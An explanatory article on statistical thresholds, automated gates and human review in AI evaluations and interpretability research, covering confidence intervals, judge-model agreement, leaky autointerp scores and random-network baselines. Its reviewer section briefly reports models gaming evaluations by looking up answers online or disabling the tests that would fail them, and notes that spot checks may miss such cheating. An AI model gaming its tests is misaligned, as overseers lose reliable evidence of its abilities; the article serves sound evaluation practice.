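# Automated Thresholds and Human Review in AI Interpretability and Evaluation

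## Thresholds, gates and human review

People who build and study AI models measure them in two main ways. In an evaluation, they give a model tasks or questions and score its output. In interpretability research, they examine the numbers the model computes internally on the way to an answer and try to work out what those numbers represent. Both tend to produce a score, and an organisation must then decide whether that score is good enough to act on. It can leave the decision to a fixed rule or a person, or split it between the two.

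Suppose a company wants a language model to fix bugs in its software. Engineers collect 100 bugs as test tasks. A program gives each bug to the model, runs the repaired code and computes the share of tasks solved. The model solves 80. The company could decide beforehand that any model that solves at least 75 will go on to a trial with real users, and that the rest will not. Alternatively, an engineer could look at the results, read some of the model's attempts and then decide whether it should go on to the trial.

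The 80% is a *statistic*, a number that a pipeline computes from its data as the basis for a decision. The 75% is a *threshold*, the value at which the verdict changes. A *gate* is a step that applies a threshold automatically and either stops the work or lets it continue. *Human review* means a person examines the statistic and the cases behind it, and can change or withhold the verdict. An engineer who sees the score on a dashboard but cannot stop the trial does not meet this definition.

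Either arrangement can produce two kinds of error. A *false pass* is a pass verdict on something that does not meet the standard, and a *false block* is a fail verdict on something that does. The company's standard is that the model will fix at least three quarters of the bugs it meets in ordinary use. The threshold of 75 out of 100 on a test is only a stand-in for that standard, so a gate can run exactly as designed and still produce a false pass.

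A high score is not always good news. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a body in which nine countries and the European Union take part, lists the assessment of cyber misuse risk among the reasons for testing a model. If the 100 tasks were break-ins to computer systems, 80 solved would be alarming, and "pass" would have to mean a score below the threshold. The same measurement fault then has opposite effects. A badly worded prompt can make a model look weaker than it is. In the bug-fixing test the likely result is a false block, which costs the company a useful tool; in the hacking test it is a false pass, and a dangerous model goes through. So each gate needs its own statement of what passing means. (The "capability thresholds" in developers' safety policies are something else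 again: levels of dangerous ability described in words.)

### Four common statistics

The *task success rate* is the simplest number used in such decisions, but even it depends on a choice between legitimate counting rules that measure different things. If a model solves a task on half of its attempts, its success rate averaged over attempts is 50%. If evaluators instead allow four tries and count the task as solved when any one succeeds, the expected rate is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%.

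A program cannot check the answers to many tasks, such as writing a summary or giving medical advice. For these tasks, evaluators often have a second language model grade the answers using a written marking scheme. Researchers call this *LLM-as-a-judge*, and the resulting statistic is a judge's score.

*Probe accuracy* measures how well a small classifier, the probe, can recover a label from a model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model processes a text. Researchers record the activations for many texts they have already labelled (as true or false, for instance), train the probe on some of them, and measure its accuracy on the rest. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) caution in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probes detect correlations, not causal variables. A probe with 95% accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not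 that the model uses it.

A probe starts from a concept that the researcher has chosen. A *sparse autoencoder* is a tool for working the other way, from the network's own parts to whatever they might mean. It exists because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, give the standard form. The autoencoder takes an activation vector x and computes a much longer vector h = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. It then tries to rebuild the original as x̂ = Vh + c. Training minimises

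‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁,

which penalises poor reconstruction and also penalises h for having many large entries, with λ setting the balance. Most entries of h end up at zero for any given text. Each entry, together with the direction in activation space that it contributes to the reconstruction, is a *feature*, and the hope is that it stands for one concept.

To identify the concept a feature represents, Wang and colleagues have a language model read examples of text on which the feature is active and write a short description. The model then uses the description to predict which new sequences activate the feature. The *automated interpretability score* is the share of those predictions that are correct, so 17 right out of 20 gives 85%.

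### Sampling error, p-values and kappa

If the engineers had picked a different 100 bugs, the model would probably not have solved exactly 80. This variation is called *sampling error*. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats test questions as random draws from a much larger imagined population of similar questions, and the true score as the average over that population. For tasks marked right or wrong, the typical size of the error (the standard error) is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 80 of 100 bugs solved, it is √(0.80 × 0.20/100) = 0.04, or four percentage points.

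A *95% confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, which here gives 80 ± 7.8, or roughly 72% to 88%. If evaluators repeated the whole exercise many times, and the assumptions held, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the 95% describes this long run of intervals, not the chance that any particular interval contains the true rate.

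The assumptions matter most when tests are small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of evaluations with known true scores and found that the usual 95% interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time at 100 questions. The interval also shrinks to zero width when a model gets every question right, even on a short test that leaves the true score uncertain. They recommend the Wilson interval, an older formula that avoids both problems and gives about 71% to 87% in the example. Treating related questions as independent causes larger errors. A hundred bugs from five programs, for example, provide less information than one bug from each of a hundred programs. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

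Sampling error alone can cause a model to pass when it should fail, or fail when it should pass. If the threshold is 75 successes out of 100, a model with a true success rate of 70% will pass about one time in six, and a model with a true rate of 80% will fail about one time in eleven.

A *p-value* is another way to describe this uncertainty. It is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if a stated hypothesis, and every other assumption in the calculation, were correct. If the model's true rate were exactly 75%, it would solve 75 tasks on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.75 × 0.25) = 4.33. A score of 80 or more begins about (79.5 − 75)/4.33 = 1.04 standard deviations above that average and would occur by chance about 15% of the time. (The calculation uses 79.5 instead of 80 because scores are whole numbers.) The gate therefore passes this model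 on evidence that a model exactly at the borderline would produce fairly often.

A p-value of 0.15 does not mean that the model has a 15% chance of being at or below the borderline. The calculation assumes that hypothesis is true, so it cannot give the hypothesis's probability. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found such errors even among people with advanced statistical training. This matters for human review because reviewers often receive these figures. Researchers also commonly compare the p-value with a cut-off of 0.05, which makes it another statistic with a threshold.

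When a model or a person does the grading, it also matters whether two graders agree. Raw agreement can be misleadingly high, because two graders who both approve nearly everything will agree most of the time without any skill. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025) gives it as κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ), where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

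Suppose a judge model and a person each approve 90% of answers and agree on 90% of them. By chance they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44. If each had approved half the answers, chance agreement would be 50%, and 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

Across 13 studies in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), judge models agreed with human experts between 66% and 96% of the time, with a median of 83%, but one study with 80% raw agreement had a kappa of only 0.59. High agreement on one kind of material also may not hold on another. In the same review, a judge model scored 0.78 on ordinary medical concepts and 0.24 on concepts that researchers had altered. Agreement among humans is a sensible baseline for these figures. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge model reached a kappa of 0.71 against six human annotators, who reached 0.76 among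 themselves, though on only 90 items.

Correlation is a poor substitute for kappa here. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) points out that a judge that marks every answer one point too low still correlates perfectly with the human graders. That error may be harmless when ranking models, but with a fixed threshold it can fail answers that the human graders would pass.

### The case for a gate

Defenders of automatic decisions first point to the time that human review takes. A transcript, the log of an AI agent's work on a single task, contains the instructions, the model's reasoning, each action it took and the results. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, says that reading transcripts by hand may take prohibitively long, increasingly so as agents work for longer on harder tasks. An automated gate removes the need for that reading. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated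 Benchmark Evaluations* describes automated tests as particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but acknowledges that they cannot meet every objective.

Gates also have the practical advantage of consistency, since they apply the same rule to every model. The International Network gives scalability and consistency as the two strengths of automated evaluation, and wants scoring criteria and graders to stay the same across the models being compared. The consistency argument is stronger for the threshold than for the score it is applied to, because when a judge model does the grading, the same answer can receive different marks on different runs.

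A gate is also hard to dispute after the results are in. If the company wrote down 75 before anyone saw a score, a manager who dislikes a 73 has to challenge the rule openly and cannot claim that 73 was acceptable all along. Statisticians have long asked for the same discipline. Greenland and colleagues describe the significance cut-off as part of a study's design, unchanged in light of the data. Pre-registration, in which researchers make a dated record of their plan before seeing the results, extends the idea to the whole analysis.

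Aircraft systems must meet specific reliability targets before they enter service. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) proposes that reliability thresholds should similarly inform the deployment of AI systems.

### The case for a reviewer

The argument for human review is that an automated gate acts on a score even when the score is wrong. Models sometimes score highly without doing the task. The International Network's examples include looking up the answers online and disabling the tests that would have failed. Scores can also be too low because a model misreads an instruction, gets the output format wrong or quietly refuses. The answer key may also be wrong. The Princeton researchers found grading errors in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, that penalised agents for correct work. An average score doesn't reveal these problems, but a person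 who reads the transcripts might notice them.

An accurate score may not measure what a decision depends on. An agent that succeeds on 70% of 100 tasks may fail on the same 30 in every run or on a different 30 each time. If the failures are always the same, its owners can keep it away from those tasks, but the success rate does not show whether they are. It also counts a badly formatted reply and a deleted production database as one failure each. Interpretability scores have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues trained 90 sparse autoencoders and found only a weak rank correlation, about 0.30, between how well a judge model could explain their features and how well those features worked for steering a model's behaviour. A gate on the explanation score would therefore be of little use to someone choosing an autoencoder for steering.

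The International Network also worries that automation affects which tests evaluators choose. It favours qualities that a machine can score, and these may displace the ones evaluators wanted to know about. Setting the threshold carefully afterwards does not fix this. Greenland and colleagues go further in their own field and hold that statistical tests should never be the sole input to a decision.

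Much of this is an argument for looking behind the score, but the reviewer need not be a person. The Princeton team had a language model audit the τ-bench transcripts and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. A person adds the authority to say that the test itself was the wrong one, and an independent check on the auditing model. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) calls for human review of any marking scheme before evaluators apply it to logs at scale.

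Human reviewers can read only a sample of transcripts. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) treats manual reading as essential but says that reading everything is impractical for large datasets, and CAISI warns that spot checks may miss infrequent behaviour such as cheating. If a model cheated in 10 of 1,000 transcripts, a reviewer who read 50 at random would miss all 10 about 60% of the time.

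## Checking that an interpretability score measures something

An automated pipeline returns an interpretability score for any network, even one with random weights, and in several published tests random networks scored close to trained ones. A pass threshold works only if the score is low when there is nothing to find, so a threshold chosen without knowing about these results may let everything through.

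### How automated scoring works

A sparse autoencoder often has tens of thousands of features, too many for people to describe by hand, so language models write the descriptions and test them. Researchers first record where each feature is active across a large body of text. One model, the explainer, then describes each feature based on passages that highlight the tokens (words or pieces of words) where it is active. A second model, the scorer, uses that description to predict the feature's activity in new passages.

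*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, gives the scorer 14 passages per feature: the two on which the feature is most active, two more drawn with a preference for high activity, and ten drawn at random. The scorer picks out the ones it expects to activate the feature. Wang and colleagues, who used this pipeline, write the share of correct predictions as

(1/M) Σ 1[ŷₘ = yₘ],

where M is the number of passages, yₘ is 1 if the feature is active in passage m and 0 if it is not, ŷₘ is the scorer's prediction, and the bracket counts 1 for each match.

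This score can be well above zero even if the scorer ignores the description. A rarely active feature will usually be inactive on all ten random passages, so a scorer that always answered "inactive" would get 10 of 14 right and score 0.71. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) used 50 active and 50 inactive passages, so the same strategy would score 0.50. A threshold of 0.75 is halfway between that baseline and a perfect score, whereas on the 14-passage test a feature can pass it with 11 correct answers, only one more than the scorer would get by always answering "inactive".

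Researchers call this yes-or-no task on whole passages *detection*. In *fuzzing*, the scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. A description that has the right topic but the wrong words scores worse on fuzzing than on detection. In *simulation*, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023, the scorer predicts how strong the activity is at every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports detection and fuzzing as an AUC, which is the probability that the scorer ranks a random active example above a random inactive one, so guessing gives 0.5.

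Simulation is the most detailed of these tests and the most expensive. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that detection and fuzzing cost at most a fifth as much, and proposes them as substitutes, partly because fuzzing tracked human scores best. But scores from different methods are not interchangeable. For one autoencoder on Pythia-160m, a small open language model, Paulo and colleagues report 74.6% on fuzzing, 70.2% on detection and a simulation score of 0.28. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* reports that even within one method, the choice of text and which examples are sampled can change scores more than the autoencoder's design does. A threshold taken from another pipeline therefore has no clear meaning.

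### Scores without an explanation

A scorer might also do well because the test examples give away the answer. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found such giveaways in three of the four public pipelines it checked.

Neuronpedia is a public website that stores descriptions and scores for features. Chen took 500 random features of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and the site's 1,001 stored fuzzing runs for them. Neuronpedia cuts each active example as a 17-token window around the point of strongest activity, so the peak falls on the middle token in 91.3% of these windows. That token is almost always marked in active examples and almost never in inactive ones. Chen wrote a rule that ignores the description and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on active and on inactive examples, was 0.979,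 compared with 0.838 for the language models given the description.

The exact figure is uncertain because Neuronpedia does not keep the marks, so Chen had to rebuild them from the site's code and guess which version had been used. With randomly placed marks on the inactive examples, the rule's score dropped to 0.880 and no longer clearly beat the language models. A second rule, which only counts the marks, scored 0.969 and does not depend on the guessed version. It works because inactive examples have 3.6 marks on average and active ones have 1.9.

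Chen found that passage order also reveals neuron activity in the simulation data that OpenAI published in 2023, which contain GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL and its predictions of their activity. The test set for each neuron mixes passages on which the neuron is highly active with random ones, and the files list the five most active passages first. Across 400 neurons, a rule that predicts activity at every token of the first five passages, and none anywhere else, had an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published simulator. Chen thought of this rule after seeing the data and marks the comparison as post hoc, so it is weaker evidence than a test of a rule fixed in advance. The comparison also doesn't show that GPT-4 exploited the order, since GPT-4 never saw the passages in that order. It does show that a score of 0.160 on these data doesn't prove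 that the predictor used a description.

The reason such a crude rule can succeed is that the correlation pools all tokens from all passages. Chen splits it into two parts:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂.

Here r_w measures how well the predictions pick out the right tokens within passages, and r_b measures how well they pick out the right passages. η² is the share of the variation in the neuron's activity that lies between passages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. A rule that gives every token in a passage the same value has η̂ = 1, so the within-passage term is zero and the score is r_b η. Someone who knew only the average activity of each passage, and nothing about its words, could therefore score η, which averages 0.288 in OpenAI's data.

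To remove the position cue, Chen built new test windows for 49 of the GPT-2 small features by cutting 64-token stretches of ordinary web text at random offsets, so that the peak could fall anywhere. The best rule based on position alone then scored 0.015. Jev, a commercial model that chooses between stated answers instead of writing text, scored 0.331 with the true descriptions and 0.013 when Chen shuffled the descriptions among features. Most of the 0.331 came from picking the right tokens within a window. An open model, Llama 3.1 8B, also scored higher with true descriptions (0.194) than with shuffled ones (0.019). So automated scoring can measure something about a description, and shuffling the descriptions is an easy way to check whether it does.

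It is less clear whether the cues have led anyone to a wrong conclusion. In Chen's preregistered test, Jev ranked the 49 features similarly on the stored Neuronpedia windows and on the new ones (a rank correlation of 0.732), and the test did not show that the position cue had reordered them. The test was not very sensitive, however. When Chen tried it on artificial rankings, it first detected harm when the cue's weight in the mix reached 0.6.

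The scores did fall, with Jev averaging 0.478 on the stored windows and 0.331 on the new ones. The cue may not explain the whole drop, because the two sets also differ in length and in their share of inactive passages. The drop may matter little to a researcher who only wants the better of two descriptions, but it matters for a gate, which compares each score with a fixed threshold. A threshold of 0.4 would pass the average feature on the stored windows and fail it on the new ones. Chen recommends reporting each score beside the best score that any rule can reach on the same items without the description.

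### Scores from networks that learned nothing

Chen's rules test the scoring data. Another check runs the same pipeline on an altered network. A pipeline's *null baseline* is the score it gives when there is nothing to find, and a common way to get one is to replace the network's trained weights with random numbers.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters and on three versions of each model that had learned little or nothing. For the first version, they redrew every weight at random, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix. For the second, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the network's input. The third was the model before training. They also built a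 control for which no explanation should work. It was the trained model with fresh random noise in place of the embedding each time a token appeared.

They then sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and scored them by fuzzing, with Llama 3.1 70B as both explainer and scorer. On the largest model, the curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The trained and randomised curves were further apart in the smallest models. Earlier work on one-layer networks also found that the scores separated trained from random, so the scores seem to become worse at telling them apart as models grow, at least within the Pythia family.

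The examples in the paper suggest why a random network scores so well. One feature from a randomised Pythia responds to the word "small", and the explainer described it as adjectives of size, which is roughly right and which a scorer can use. Random layers scramble the numbers that represent a word in the same way each time, so the word remains recognisable. Heap and colleagues give a simple version of the mathematics, in which the input is x = Dz plus noise. Here z is a list of possible concepts, few of them present at once, and D maps them into a shorter vector. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives WDz plus noise, which is still a mixture of the same few concepts, so the autoencoder can recover them even though the network did not create them.

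The score is meant to measure how accurate explanations are, and the explanations of the random network's features are often accurate, so a high score for them can be correct. But researchers usually cite a high score as evidence that they have found something the network learned, and the experiment shows that the score can be high without any learning. Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders find nothing extra in trained networks, only that average scores fail to show it.

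A second statistic, how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens, did distinguish the trained model from the randomised ones. In the trained model this spread increased with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomised models it stayed low, because most features responded to only one word or a few. Only the trained model had features that were active on many different words and still had a description that predicted their activity well, and an average over 100 features hides this difference.

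In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) left the language model intact and fixed part of the autoencoder at random values, either the directions of its features or their pattern of activity. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, so a threshold of 0.85 would have passed both. They were also close on sparse probing, which predicts a label from a few features (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly ahead on a test that edits the model's behaviour through the autoencoder's features (0.73 against 0.72). On artificial data where the researchers knew the true features, three of the four autoencoder designs they tested recovered only 7–9% of them, even though the reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variance.

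### Testing against randomised networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this kind of comparison into a formal test. The title refers to a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The standard analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons.

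The paper reproduces the effect in BERT, an older language model, with random weights. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, each labeled positive or negative, and averaged the activations in each layer. Several components of the averaged activations correlated with the label at p < 0.05, and a simple probe predicted the label better than chance. The correlations would probably not survive a correction for multiple comparisons. The probe result is harder to dismiss, because a random network's activations still carry information about the words in its input.

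The paper distinguishes four kinds of failure. In *estimation error*, the result depends on the particular sample or random seed. In *misspecification*, even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly. In *non-identifiability*, several incompatible explanations fit equally well. In the fourth, the measured quantity does not match the claim, as when someone takes a probe's success to show that the network computes sentiment. The random BERT case involves both estimation error and this mismatch.

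Comparison with randomised networks addresses much of the mismatch. Researchers run the whole analysis on the real network and on B randomised ones, and compute

p = (1 + number of randomised scores at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1).

Suppose a pipeline gives a trained network an average explanation score of 0.80. The researchers randomise the weights 20 times, train a new autoencoder on each randomised network, and run the same explainer and scorer. The 20 scores range from 0.72 to 0.78 and average 0.75. None reaches 0.80, so p = 1/21, or 0.048. If one had scored 0.81, p would have been 2/21, or 0.095.

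The 1 added to the numerator and denominator counts the real network. If training had made no difference to the score, the real network would be one more draw, equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the ranking, so it would come first one time in 21. The same reasoning applies for any B. A larger B allows smaller p-values and makes the verdict depend less on a single network. With 99 randomised networks, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01, and p reaches 0.05 when four of them match the real score.

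A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, but the gap can still be small. In the example, the trained network scores 0.05 above the null baseline, which is 20% of the 0.25 between that baseline and a perfect score. For Korznikov and colleagues' figures, the same calculation is (0.90 − 0.87)/(1 − 0.87), or 23%. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement in the same way. If the baseline were 0.50, the score for guessing, the trained network's 0.80 would seem to be 60% of the way to a perfect score. A gate at 0.70 would pass the trained network and all 20 random ones.

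The calculation assumes that a perfect set of features would score 1, but mistakes by the scorer may prevent this. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) has a design that can check this assumption, using artificial data with 16,384 known features. It includes an oracle, a stand-in for an autoencoder that returns exactly the true directions and activities of 4,096 of those features. It also includes autoencoders with random weights or shuffled directions. A sound test should put the oracle at the top of its scale and these damaged versions at the bottom.

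*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tries its own remedy on probes, with 100 randomised networks in each case:

| What the probe predicts | Network | Result against randomised networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a film review | BERT | No layer significantly better, though every layer clearly beats guessing |
| Part of speech of a word | BERT | Only the middle layers significantly better |
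| Location of a named place | Pythia-160m | The final layers clearly better |

Despite the sentiment result, BERT's training may have added sentiment information. Its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, and a larger study might confirm it. The layers that failed the part-of-speech test also contain grammatical information, but not clearly more than the input words already carried. A word such as "the" almost always plays the same grammatical role, so its identity is enough to predict that role, and random layers preserve the word's identity.

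In the third case the researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates. The random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, while the trained layers raised it slightly. Someone who compared the trained network with random guessing would have credited its layers with knowledge that mostly came from the embeddings.

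What a passed test means therefore depends on what researchers randomise. Redrawing every weight tests whether training mattered. Keeping the embeddings tests whether the layers above them add anything, and shuffling the labels tests only whether the probe has found a real association. The paper recommends that researchers report which they used. It also argues that the tests need not take much compute, since 20 randomised networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05 and some comparisons need only one pass of the text through the network. This applies more to probes than to autoencoders, because each randomised network needs its own autoencoder.

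### When several explanations fit

Beating the null baseline shows that a score reflects something about the trained network, but not that the explanation is useful for a given purpose. Wang and colleagues found only a weak link between explanation scores and steering, and the link disappeared when they repeated the comparison with only the features that most changed the model's next-word predictions.

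It also doesn't show that the explanation is the only one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as the most fundamental problem. The problem is clearest with circuits. A *circuit* is a part of a network that researchers claim carries out a particular task. They test the claim by disabling everything outside the circuit (*ablation*) and measuring how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full network's output. The result is a *faithfulness* score.

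In a small example from the paper, a network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. If a researcher proposes A as the circuit and tests this by setting B to 0, the output still equals X every time. Proposing B, or both units together, gives the same perfect result. All three circuits have the same faithfulness score, so a comparison with randomised networks cannot distinguish them. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between A and B, which are the same size.

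A different experiment can separate the candidate circuits. If the researchers force A to 1 while the input is 0, the real network outputs 1. The circuit with only B predicts 0, so it is wrong. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A, which leaves the circuit with both units. In a large network, though, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will separate the candidates. The paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits in such cases. It cites 2025 work by Méloux and colleagues, who searched small networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour. More than one remained even after they kept only the most faithful and smallest circuits.

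A faithfulness score also depends on how the researchers disable the rest of the network. They can remove whole components (nodes) or only the connections between them (edges). They can replace what they remove with its average activation over a set of reference prompts, or with its activation on some other prompt, which is called resampling. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) compared these options on a published circuit. Resampling gave lower faithfulness than averaging, but the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. With averaging, the score rose as the set of reference prompts grew. The paper adds that the original researchers might have found a different circuit, and so given a different account of the algorithm, if they had used a different method.

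In a second 2025 study that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites, Méloux and colleagues also found that the results of an automated method for finding circuits changed with minor experimental choices. A gate on faithfulness would therefore have to specify the ablation method, the replacement values and the reference prompts along with the threshold, since the same circuit could pass or fail depending on these choices.

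## Setting the threshold

A threshold on an interpretability score has to be above the null baseline, but that still leaves a wide range of possible values. A team can narrow the range before it has any results by stating the standard in words, estimating how much harm each kind of error would do, choosing a decision rule, and working out how many test cases the rule needs.

### The standard and the costs

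If a company wants a language model to sort customers' messages by department, the standard should describe ordinary use, as with the bug-fixing model. For example, the company could require the model to send at least 90% of a week's messages to the right department.

The wording of the claim also determines which test cases count as independent. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives the example of 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people, which count as only 30 independent cases if the claim is about new people.

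The company needs a second figure because no test of practical size can distinguish a true rate of 90% from one of 89%. It decides that a model at 85% or below would cause more work than it saves. It has no strong view about models between the two figures.

On a fixed set of test cases, a stricter threshold reduces false passes but increases false blocks. *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) describes this trade-off as unavoidable in any system of gates. The right threshold depends on how serious each kind of error is.

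Let q be the probability, given the test result, that the system is unacceptable. Let c_pass be the cost of a false pass and c_block the cost of a false block. Passing the system is an error only if it is unacceptable, so the expected cost of passing it is q × c_pass. Blocking is an error only if the system is acceptable, so the expected cost of blocking is (1 − q) × c_block. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

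(1 − q) × c_block < q × c_pass,

which rearranges to

q > c_block / (c_block + c_pass).

The rule assumes that correct decisions cost nothing. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so the company doesn't need exact sums of money.

Suppose the company updates its message sorter every week and can undo a bad update within an hour. A false pass costs $500 in messages that staff must sort again, and a false block costs $2,000 in engineers' time. The cutoff is 2,000/(2,000 + 500), or 0.8, so the company should block an update only if it is more than 80% likely to be unacceptable.

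For a dangerous-capability test, "unacceptable" could mean that the model can carry out serious cyberattacks. If a false pass would be a thousand times as bad as a false block, the cutoff is 1/1,001, so the developer should hold the model back if there is more than about a 0.1% chance that it has this ability. Nobody knows this ratio precisely, but even a ratio of 100 would give a cutoff of about 1%.

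To turn a cutoff into a test score, the company also needs to know how common bad updates are. Suppose half of its updates have a true rate of 90% and the other half 85%. After x correct answers out of 100, the odds that an update is one of the good ones are

(0.90/0.85)ˣ × (0.10/0.15)¹⁰⁰⁻ˣ.

With a cutoff of 0.8, the company should pass any update that scores at least 85. If bad updates went unnoticed for weeks, making a false pass four times as harmful as a false block, the cutoff would be 0.2 and the threshold 91. If, in addition, only one update in ten were good, the threshold would rise to 96. With a cutoff of 0.001, the test would be too short to pass any update, because even a score of 100 out of 100 leaves a 0.003 chance that the true rate is 85%.

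### Using the raw score

A simpler approach is to use the standard itself as the threshold and pass any update that gets at least 90 of 100 messages right. The binomial distribution shows how often this gate makes mistakes. An update with true rate p passes with probability

Σ C(100, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 90 to 100,

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k messages from 100. An update with a true rate of 85% passes about 10% of the time. An update at exactly 90%, which meets the standard, fails about 42% of the time.

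The gate is weaker if engineers can rerun it until the update passes. With up to three tries, the 85% update passes about 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* (2026) criticises evaluation pipelines for treating language models as deterministic, when their results vary with sampling, hardware and the test environment. An engineer who thinks of the model as deterministic could easily mistake a failed run for a glitch and rerun the gate without intending to cheat.

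The 27% assumes new messages for each run. With the same 100 messages, only the model's randomness would change the results, and reruns would help a bad update less. If the company had instead planned three runs of 100 new messages from the start and required 270 correct answers in total, the 85% update would have passed less than 1% of the time, because the bad runs would have counted too.

### Confidence bounds and sample size

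The company can limit false passes by applying the threshold to a confidence bound instead of the raw score. It could pass an update only if the one-sided 95% lower bound on the update's true rate is above 85%. An update whose true rate is 85% or lower would then pass at most 5% of the time.

The Clopper–Pearson method calculates this bound directly from the binomial distribution. An update with a true rate of 85% scores 91 or more out of 100 about 5.5% of the time, and 92 or more about 2.7% of the time. The threshold is therefore 92. But an update with a true rate of 90% now fails 68% of the time, which is much worse than under the raw-score gate. Only a larger test reduces both errors:

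| Test messages | Correct answers needed | 85% update passes | 90% update fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92 (92.0%) | 3% | 68% |
| 200 | 179 (89.5%) | 4% | 35% |
| 300 | 266 (88.7%) | 4% | 19% |
| 500 | 439 (87.8%) | 4% | 5% |

The required percentage falls as the test grows because the bound moves closer to the score. A standard approximation gives the number of cases directly:

n = [(z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]².

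Here p₀ is the unacceptable rate and p₁ the acceptable one, and z_α and z_β are both 1.645 if each error may occur 5% of the time. If p₀ is 85% and p₁ is 90%, n is about 470. Raising p₀ to 87.5% halves the gap and increases n to about 1,700.

The standard needs two figures, because if the company had required the lower bound to be above 90%, an update at exactly 90% would fail at least 95% of the time, however large the test.

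Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper–Pearson intervals wider than necessary and prefer Wilson intervals. On the 100-message test, a score of 91 would pass using the Wilson lower bound, and the 85% update would pass 5.5% of the time. The difference hardly matters for a message sorter, but if false passes would do serious harm, a guaranteed limit on them may be worth the extra false blocks.

In a dangerous-capability test, the developer needs an upper bound on the model's success rate, because success is the bad outcome. If the model fails all n hacking tasks, the one-sided 95% upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is about 1% for 300 tasks and 3% for 100, so a model that fails all 100 could still succeed about once in every 33 attempts.

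*Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (2026) tests a small language model whose output needs outside approval before release. It uses both an upper and a lower Clopper–Pearson bound, and its decision rule has three possible outcomes, so a small number of releases doesn't automatically count as success or failure.

All these numbers assume independent test cases. When questions come in related groups, researchers should use clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences that Miller recommended for language model evaluations in 2024. The required sample size grows with the square of the standard error, so tripling the standard error requires nine times as many questions. By Miller's figures, the 9,622 questions in DROP provide about as much information as 1,040 independent ones. The 2,500 questions in MGSM, which poses the same 250 maths problems in ten languages, provide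 about as much as 700.

Clustering is also a problem on small tests. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, confidence intervals based on clustered standard errors still had the wrong coverage when there was little data. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters worked well at every sample size.

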